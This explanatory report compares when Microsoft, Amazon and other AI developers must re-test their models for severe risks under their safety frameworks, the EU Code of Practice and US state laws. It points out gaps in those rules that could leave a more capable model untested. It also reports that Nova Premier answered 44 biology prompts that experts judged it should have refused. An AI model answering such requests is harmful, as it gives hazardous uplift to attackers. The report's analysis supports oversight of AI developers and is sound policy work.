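# When Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon require new risk evaluations of their AI models

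## What an evaluation trigger is, and what the Seoul commitments and later laws require

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company tests its most capable models for severe risks and responds to the results. The risks are usually help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

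A framework also has to specify when the company tests a model again. An evaluation trigger is the event, measurement or date that calls for a new risk evaluation. It may be a release, a rise in the model's abilities, a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) or the passing of six months. METR found a rule on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks, and none in those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI. Some of these findings are out of date because at least three of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI rewrote their rules between December 2025 and June 2026.

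### Why one test does not last

A risk evaluation tests one version of a model, in one set-up, with the methods available at the time, and all three change. Developers keep training a model after its first release. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and they use other post-training methods to make it reason for longer or follow instructions better. A model that could not plan a cyberattack in March may be able to plan one in June under the same product name.

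A model's abilities can also improve without any change to its weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer may connect the model to a web browser, let it use more computing power on each answer, or wrap it in scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. New forms of release matter because they change who can reach the model and how much the company still controls. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the model if a later test goes badly.

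Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, also improves, so a low score from last year may only mean that the elicitation was poor.

### The five parts of a trigger

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer that METR does not offer as a recommendation, gives an unusually concrete rule. The developer runs light, possibly automated evaluations each time effective compute doubles. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models trained by different methods can be compared.) The developer also runs them after each phase of post-training, when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks, and before new teams get access to it, it gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations. The rule contains several separate choices, and a company can be stricter on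 some than on others.

| Part of the trigger | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen before a test falls due | The company is about to give the model a web browser |
| Comparison baseline | Which earlier model or test serves as the yardstick for change | Twice the effective compute of the last version that the company tested |
| Depth of the test | How thorough the new evaluation has to be | An automated benchmark run, as against weeks of work by outside experts |
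| Force of the verb | Whether the company binds itself | "We will re-evaluate", as against "we may re-evaluate" |
| Who decides | Whose judgement settles that the trigger applies | A safety committee rules on whether an update is "major" |

A rule that requires retesting after a set amount of change can be ineffective if it has no specified baseline. Suppose a company must retest whenever effective compute doubles, and it ships five updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5. If the baseline is the version just before each update, none of the five requires a new evaluation, although together they raise effective compute to about 7.6 times its starting level. If the baseline is the last version the company tested, the second update requires a new evaluation because effective compute has reached 2.25 times that baseline.

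More frequent evaluations tend to be shallower. An automated benchmark takes few enough resources to run after every stage of training, but a study with biologists or professional hackers does not, so a framework that promises frequent tests may be promising shallow ones. Many rules are also worded less firmly than "will" but more firmly than "may". A company that says it "will, as appropriate" run a test has committed to running it only if it later judges the test appropriate, so it matters who in the company makes that judgment.

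A trigger determines when a company must evaluate a model, while a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires safeguards. In METR's template, for example, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks when it can solve, half of the time, offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This threshold doesn't specify when the company must run the test, so a model can stay above it for months without being tested if no trigger requires a new evaluation.

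### What the companies promised in Seoul

Most frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul commitments. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI were among the sixteen. The others were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, the French company Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, and METR puts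 their number at four. All of them pledged to publish a safety framework. The original deadline was the next summit, in France.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. Signatories agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They make a weaker promise about training, agreeing to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training".

Deployment is the only event in that passage that definitely requires an assessment. It is unclear whether an update to a model already on sale counts as a new deployment, or whether use by the company's own staff counts as deployment at all. The word "lifecycle" plainly includes the period after release, but the passage doesn't specify an event, interval or amount of change that would require a new assessment, or a baseline for comparison. The guidance on depth is general. Assessments should consider the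 model's capabilities, the context in which companies develop and deploy it, and how well the safeguards work. The companies decide what is appropriate.

Another of the commitments comes closer to repeat testing. Signatories set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to crossing them. Monitoring would make little sense as a single measurement, but the text gives no schedule for it. The definition of "frontier AI" further weakens the pledge over time. It covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model that was at the frontier when the company released it may no longer be covered a year later, while people are still using it and finding new ways to get more out of it.

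Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. With this much latitude, companies with very different frameworks can all claim to satisfy the same pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after Seoul and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

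### The European Code of Practice

Unlike the Seoul commitments, which are pledges, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. It places extra obligations on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, including duties to evaluate the models and to assess and reduce their risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these obligations. Its safety chapter, available in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the most detailed of the official texts on when a company should test a model again.

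Signatories to the Code must write a framework that describes and justifies the trigger points at which they run lighter evaluations during a model's life. They choose the trigger points themselves, but the Code suggests they could define them by time, training compute, stages of development, user access, computing power per answer, or the tools and other means of action available to the model. These lighter evaluations may be automated and need not meet the Code's quality standards. The company broadens its assessment or starts a full one based on their results and other evidence, including monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents.

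In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The evaluations must meet a much higher standard. Elicitation must at least match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Testers need proper access to the model and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also take part unless one of two exceptions applies. The company can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the risks.

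A company must carry out the full process on three kinds of occasion. The first is before it places the model on the EU market. The second is when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its earlier case for calling the risks acceptable. The Code's examples are further post-training, access to more tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, and better evaluation methods. The third is when a condition occurs that the company has said would invalidate its justification. Each company must list the foreseeable conditions of this kind in advance, in the report on the model that it sends to the EU's AI Office. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the new assessment, the company must finish the assessment before it makes the change available on the market.

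The remaining trigger is based on the calendar. At least every six months, a signatory sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market, based on a full assessment. The exceptions are broad. No update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of action have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk identified.

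This last exception is the Code's version of an inherited rating, in which a model takes over the risk judgement made about a predecessor. It works risk by risk and needs a "safe reference model". The reference must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have reached the market before publication of the Code. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The newer model then qualifies under three conditions:

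- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

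A company that meets these conditions is excused from outside evaluation for that risk, and if every risk qualifies, from the six-monthly update as well. Siméon Campos, speaking in *The EU Code of Practice*, called the clause "pretty broad ranging". He has a point, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process, and the comparison rests on lightweight benchmarks, the tests most likely to miss a specialised danger. But newer reference models must have completed a full assessment, which seems to prevent long chains in which each version is rated by comparison with the one before. The company must leave a safety margin for measurement error, and if the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

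The Code is more specific than the Seoul text. It sets out events that trigger an evaluation, a baseline, two levels of testing and one fixed interval, and it words nearly all of these as things a company "will" do. The company still makes the first judgement on whether a change is "material", but under the Code it has to explain its reasoning in a report that a regulator reads.

### The Commission's guidelines: when a model counts as new

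The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, explain whom these parts of the AI Act cover. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces these parts and will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the date of guidelines on the same subject, which may be a misprint because it is exactly a year later.

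Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so to carry systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that level or learning that it will, which can be before training has finished. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. Crossing the threshold triggers the whole set of duties, and no further test is then required at 2 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 unless the company has written such a step into its own framework.

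The 10^25 threshold is also becoming outdated. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

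The passage that matters more for repeat testing defines what counts as the same model. The European Commission concedes that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because companies compress models, merge their weights and train smaller ones on the output of larger ones. Under its broad definition, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission therefore usually counts a fine-tuned successor from the same company as the same model, even under a new name. The provider must still assess the risks continuously throughout that life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

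Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one sixth of the threshold in this example. A modifier that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

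The one-third rule would matter to any of the four companies only when that company builds on a model that someone else developed, so the rule is not a general trigger for retesting. When Microsoft or Meta retrains its own model, the Code's tests for material change apply instead, regardless of the fraction of compute used.

### European dates and signatories

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Full enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine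 providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Since every provision on trigger points, full assessments and six-monthly reports is in the safety chapter, xAI has accepted the same rules on retesting as Amazon and Microsoft.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so it must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. A provider that does not sign can show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's obligations, and the Commission judges whether those means suffice. Meta has not accepted the Code's six-month interval or its conditions for relying on an earlier model.

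### California and New York: reports on "substantially modified" models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million.

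*SB 53*, from the California Legislature, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must include a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its own framework and their results. The law does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore chooses both which changes trigger a report and the baseline they are measured against.

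California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but it does not itself order new tests. A company that writes that it "will" re-evaluate a model after a major update can therefore breach state law by failing to do so, while the statute adds little if the company writes "may". According to the law firm ZwillGen, the legislature left out several of the stricter requirements of an earlier bill, SB 1047, including safety procedures before training and yearly third-party audits.

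SB 53 sets two recurring deadlines for large developers, but neither triggers new model testing. Developers must review their framework documents at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they have nothing new to summarise if they made no new assessment in that period.

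New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected at the time that it imposed broad duties without enough precision. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects, with a few important differences. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding as of December 2026.

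The amended act uses California's rule for repeat reporting. As IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, a developer must publish a transparency report before or while deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. One difference from California's law is that the act gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use these powers to define "substantially modified", and companies would then no longer be the only ones deciding which changes trigger a new report.

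## Microsoft: a screening test that can lead to a deeper one

Microsoft uses the European, Californian and New York laws to decide which of its own models it tests for severe risks, under the February 2026 edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the version now in force. At first, under the February 2025 edition, it chose models mainly by what it expected them to be able to do.

The process has two stages in both versions. Microsoft first screens a model on general benchmarks, a step it calls a leading indicator assessment. It runs a deeper capability assessment only if the model does well enough. This second assessment tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

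### The screening

Microsoft screens for six general abilities that it regards as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

None of these is dangerous in itself. The assumption is that a model that cannot plan over many steps or reason about chemistry will be of little use to someone making a weapon. In 2026 Microsoft added that, with advice from outside experts, it works out how an attack might happen and which technical bottlenecks the attacker would face, then uses those bottlenecks in the screening to rule out some scenarios early.

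Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks, but it sets three conditions for them. The best models must typically score below 70 percent on the benchmark. It must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough prompts to even out the random variation in a model's answers.

The 70 percent rule excludes tests that are too easy to separate one strong model from another. It also forces Microsoft to keep replacing its benchmarks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's reasoning model, compares the model with its competitors on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The best score was above 75 percent on seven of them. Only SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks on which the best model scored 58.6 percent, would have met the rule. Because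 the tests may change between screenings, Microsoft often can't measure a model's progress by comparing its January and July scores.

Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), after pre-training, after post-training, and before deployment. It then repeats the screening for every model in scope at least once every six months, to detect capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Microsoft doesn't say how many times it screens during pre-training, or how much compute it may use between those screenings.

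The 2025 version had no screening right after post-training, so Microsoft might have discovered a large gain in capability only when it tested the finished model close to release. Post-training can produce such gains. For example, MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason step by step during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Microsoft AI had given it no examples of such reasoning beforehand.

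### What counts as "frontier capabilities"

A model goes on to the second stage if it demonstrates "frontier capabilities" in the screening. Microsoft defined this term in a 2025 footnote as either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities or performance beyond the frontier in a majority of them (at least four).

Microsoft therefore compared a model with the best existing performance, not with the model's own earlier results. Suppose the best model scored 60 percent on a benchmark and a Microsoft model improved from 30 to 55 percent. The improvement would not have met the definition, even if it made the model much more useful to an attacker. Matching the frontier was not enough either, although it is enough under the Seoul commitments. Microsoft also did not specify how large a "significant" jump had to be.

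The 2026 version has no definition. Microsoft kept the sentence that sends models with frontier capabilities to the second stage, but removed the footnote containing the definition. That footnote was attached to the old sentence on which models to screen, and Microsoft may have dropped it only because it rewrote that sentence. The change log doesn't list the removal, unless it falls under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

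Microsoft now has more freedom to decide which models go to the second stage. It can send a model there for only equalling its rivals, which the old definition didn't require, or decide that a model ahead of them on one ability doesn't qualify. The missing definition also weakens the framework's legal force, because a regulator enforcing California's SB 53 would struggle to prove that Microsoft had wrongly skipped a deeper assessment when nobody outside the company knows what triggers one.

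### The deeper capability assessment

In the second stage, testers first evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, partly by acting as adversaries. They record their assumptions, methods and results, along with any doubts about the test's validity. Experts at Microsoft who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators, who may test the model themselves or only review what Microsoft did.

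The testers also try to bring out the model's full capabilities. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. Finally, Microsoft considers factors outside the model, including how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and open-weight models.

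Microsoft then rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each area. In cyber operations, for example, a model is high risk if it meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. Microsoft may deploy a model with low or medium ratings. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards, followed by another evaluation to confirm that the risk has fallen to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk sufficiently.

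The 2025 version covered three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which includes automating AI research. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it has no capability thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them. It therefore has no published basis for giving a model one of the four ratings there.

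### The two versions compared

| Clause | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Models it is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects may have them | Models in scope of frontier-model requirements in applicable laws |
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations in pre-training | No general figure; the laws set their own |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the base model's compute |
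| Screening during development | During pre-training, after pre-training, before deployment | The same, plus after post-training |
| Calendar trigger for screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Condition for the deeper assessment | "Frontier capabilities", with a definition | "Frontier capabilities", without a definition |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk profile |
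| Review of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

In the change log, Microsoft describes the new edition as a one-year update following the completion of the European Code of Practice and the two state laws. It says it changed the scope to align with regulations and slowed its reviews of the framework to match its regulatory obligations.

### Which models Microsoft screens

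In 2025 Microsoft used the compute trigger as a backstop to its own judgement. It called the correlation between pre-training compute and performance "imperfect" and said it would revisit the compute threshold as training became more efficient and as developers found other ways to improve models, such as using more computing power for each answer.

Because Microsoft now relies on the laws, it has to screen models that reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations where the Act applies, a tenth of the compute that the 2025 trigger required. But a model below the legal thresholds is no longer screened just because Microsoft is trying to build something at the frontier. If the European Commission raises its threshold, Microsoft will have fewer models to screen even if its framework stays the same.

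MAI-Thinking-1 shows how close a model can be to the line. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token. (Active parameters are the weights that the model uses at any one time, and a token is a word or part of a word.) Microsoft AI gives 35 billion active parameters and a total of 33.55 trillion tokens for pre-training and mid-training, a shorter phase that follows it:

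6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3.355 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^24

That is about 70 percent of the European threshold and 7 percent of the old Microsoft trigger. Reinforcement learning adds to the total and could conceivably take it past 10^25. The threshold that applies may also depend on where Microsoft sells the model. A model sold only outside Europe might need to reach the 10^26 operations in the Californian law before the framework requires any screening. In June 2026, Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), which describes a coding model built from an early version of MAI-Thinking-1, listed the larger model as "coming soon to the EU".

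### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

Microsoft now also screens a model after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. The European Commission uses the same fraction for companies that modify someone else's model, but Microsoft applies it to its own models as well.

When Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into a third-party model, it uses the same fallback as the Commission, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is cautious for the largest models. If another company trained a model with an undisclosed 3 × 10^26 operations, a third of the true figure would be 10^26, and the fallback would require a screening at one thirtieth of that. The fallback would be ten times too lenient for a model trained with only 10^24 operations, but Microsoft intends it for third-party frontier models, which are likely to be well above that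 size.

A third of the original compute is still a lot of fine-tuning. For MAI-Thinking-1, it would be equivalent to training on another 11 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI used 3.55 trillion tokens for all of mid-training, which strengthened the model's science, mathematics and coding before reinforcement learning. A later phase of that size would fall well short of the trigger, and Microsoft doesn't say whether several smaller fine-tunes count together. The six-monthly screening would eventually cover such changes in a model already in scope, but not in one that was originally too small to be in scope.

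### From a fixed interval to "material changes"

The largest reduction is in how often Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment. Under the 2025 rules, a model that had been through one would go through another at least every six months. Microsoft now repeats it only if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model and significant fine-tuning that might affect one of the dangerous abilities, and the list ends with "etc."

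Microsoft wrote in its change log that it made the change "to align with emerging industry standards", but didn't say which standards. The European Code of Practice, which Microsoft signed, has a similar rule on material changes but also requires a report every six months, with exceptions. Microsoft may therefore still have to give the AI Office the kind of regular assessment it removed from its own framework.

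A reasonable argument for the change is that a deeper assessment takes a lot of skilled work and may reveal little when repeated on a model that nobody has altered. But risk can increase while the model stays the same. Suppose Microsoft completes a deeper assessment in January, and in March outside researchers publish a prompting method that makes the model much better at hacking. Microsoft would have had to run another deeper assessment by July under the 2025 rules. It now has to run only the general screening by then, plus a deeper assessment if it decides that the discovery counts as a material change.

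It is also unclear whether a model that has already had a deeper assessment needs another if it shows frontier capabilities again in a six-monthly screening. Microsoft says in one sentence that "any model" with such capabilities goes to the second stage, but its rule on timing mentions only material changes. A sharp rise in the screening results would be good evidence of a material change, but Microsoft doesn't say it would treat such a rise as one.

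Neither the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework nor the current one assigns anyone to decide whether a model has frontier capabilities. The current version doesn't assign the decision on material changes either. Microsoft does name the executives who approve a deployment, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 90 percent for publishing its governance structure, based on the 2025 version.

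### The case for proportionate testing, and a weakness

Microsoft defends the two stages as "targeted and proportional". It develops and uses many models, and builds a lot of them for speed and efficiency rather than advanced abilities. It believes screening identifies highly capable models before the risks emerge, without placing unnecessary requirements on the others. The less capable models still fall under the company's general AI governance programme, which has its own evaluations and safeguards. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator currently available.

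The argument works better for models whose abilities rise together than for a specialised model, which may be unremarkable at general reasoning and very good at one dangerous task. Microsoft has built specialised models for cyber defence. Its *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model with only 5 billion active parameters, fine-tuned to find and repair security flaws. When Microsoft replaced 80 percent of the models in MDASH, its code-scanning system, with this one, the system's score on CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 vulnerability analysis tasks, rose from 88.4 to 95.95 percent. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced a successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, that beats OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

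These models don't prove that the screening has missed a danger. Tested alone, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write code that exploits a flaw. The screening also includes software engineering and tool use among its six abilities, so it has a fair chance of detecting hacking ability. Biology is more worrying, because the only closely related category is scientific and mathematical reasoning, and a model could answer detailed questions about handling a particular virus without scoring well on such a test.

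Microsoft tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's cyber skills directly rather than relying on general benchmarks. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested the model on generating malware, finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long tasks. Microsoft also gave only selected customers access because attackers can use the same skills.

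Microsoft plans to make this kind of testing part of the first stage by moving the screening towards "a more direct assessment" of the dangerous abilities as evaluations mature. It made the same promise in almost the same words in 2025. The 2026 edition of the framework adds the two new risk areas to that promise but doesn't give a date.

### What Microsoft has published about its own models

The published documents for MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released in June and July 2026, include no result that Microsoft identifies as a leading indicator assessment under the framework, and no rating from low to critical.

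For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI reports general benchmarks, attempts to break through the safeguards, and tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal tests show how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so they don't measure how much it could help an attacker who had removed them. Microsoft AI put structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". Its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

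Leaving out these tests didn't necessarily violate the framework. The model may have been below the legal thresholds, or Microsoft may have screened it and found no frontier capabilities. The second explanation is plausible, since Microsoft AI acknowledges that the model "does not lead the field". But outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether Microsoft screened the model at all. Microsoft promises to publish "relevant evaluations" and a model's risk classification, but it doesn't specifically promise to publish screening results, and a model that never reaches the second stage receives no classification.

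The card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash comes closest to a published screening. Microsoft writes that it tested areas that can serve as "leading indicators of cyber capability", and it gives scores on several public cyber benchmarks. But it doesn't connect these tests to the framework, and they measure hacking skills directly, while the framework's screening measures general skills.

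## Amazon: before release and before major updates

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires risk evaluations before the company releases a new frontier model and before it makes a major update to a model it has already deployed. Amazon doesn't repeat any of these evaluations on a fixed schedule, whereas Microsoft does so with its screening. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no later version of Amazon's framework.

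### The rule

Amazon says it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before it deploys new frontier models. It also promises to re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities".

Amazon's commitment on updates is fairly firm. It says it "will" re-evaluate a model before any major update that "could" make the model more capable, so a possible gain is enough to require a test. But someone has to predict that gain before there are any test results. Microsoft can use its screening scores to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment. Amazon describes no comparable light test, so a team that expects little from an update may never learn that the update made the model much better at finding security flaws.

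The statement about training is vaguer. Amazon doesn't say at which stages it tests, how often, or how thoroughly.

### From capability test to launch decision

Amazon has a capability threshold in each of three areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model's instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model would enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
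- **Automated AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

In the first two areas, the model's help counts only if it goes materially beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".

Amazon begins with a maximal capability evaluation to establish the "outer bounds" of what the model can do. This evaluation uses automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the development team adds safeguards, and Amazon runs a safeguards evaluation to check that they work. Elsewhere, Amazon promises both evaluations for all its frontier models, so it is unclear whether a model below every threshold also gets a safeguards evaluation.

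Amazon then reviews the results as part of its launch process. If a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluators report this to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Amazon promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards are adequate. It also promises to publish information about the evaluation in connection with the launch.

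This procedure is written for launches. Amazon doesn't say whether a major update goes through all of it or only a shorter set of tests.

### Undefined terms and missing triggers

Amazon doesn't define "frontier model", "major" or "meaningfully", although these words determine when the rule applies. It also doesn't specify what an update should be compared with, so a long run of small updates might never count as a major one. It doesn't say who decides whether an update is major. In October 2025, Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, a voluntary disclosure, reworded the condition as updates that "could materially enhance model capabilities", but "materially" is no easier to apply than "meaningfully".

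The framework contains no compute figure. Outsiders couldn't check one, because Amazon doesn't disclose its training compute, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. The only fixed interval is for reviewing the framework itself, which Amazon promises to do at least once a year. The *Generative AI Development Disclosure* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, mentions "periodic assessments as appropriate for the service", but in a passage about how well its AI services perform.

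Amazon also doesn't explicitly require a new evaluation when it gives a model new tools or makes it available to more people. The phrase "underlying capabilities" may exclude gains that come from a browser or better prompts rather than from new weights. Amazon's commitment to evaluate "on an ongoing basis" may cover these cases in practice, but it doesn't require a test on any particular occasion. Amazon's October report also describes continuous monitoring after deployment through automated detection and content filters, which can catch misuse but don't measure what the model can do.

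### The two published evaluations

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team has published detailed evaluations of two models under the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable model of the first Nova generation. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers a reasoning model from the second. The team concluded that both models were below all three thresholds. Both models were new, so neither evaluation shows how Amazon applies its rule on major updates.

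The 2026 report compares the two models with the older Nova Pro:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Written answers on laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
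| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Both newer models beat expert virologists on the virology test, where the experts average 22.1 percent even with internet access. Amazon also used human testers, because outscoring experts doesn't mean that either model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

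To test Nova Premier, the outside firm Nemesys Insights selected 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

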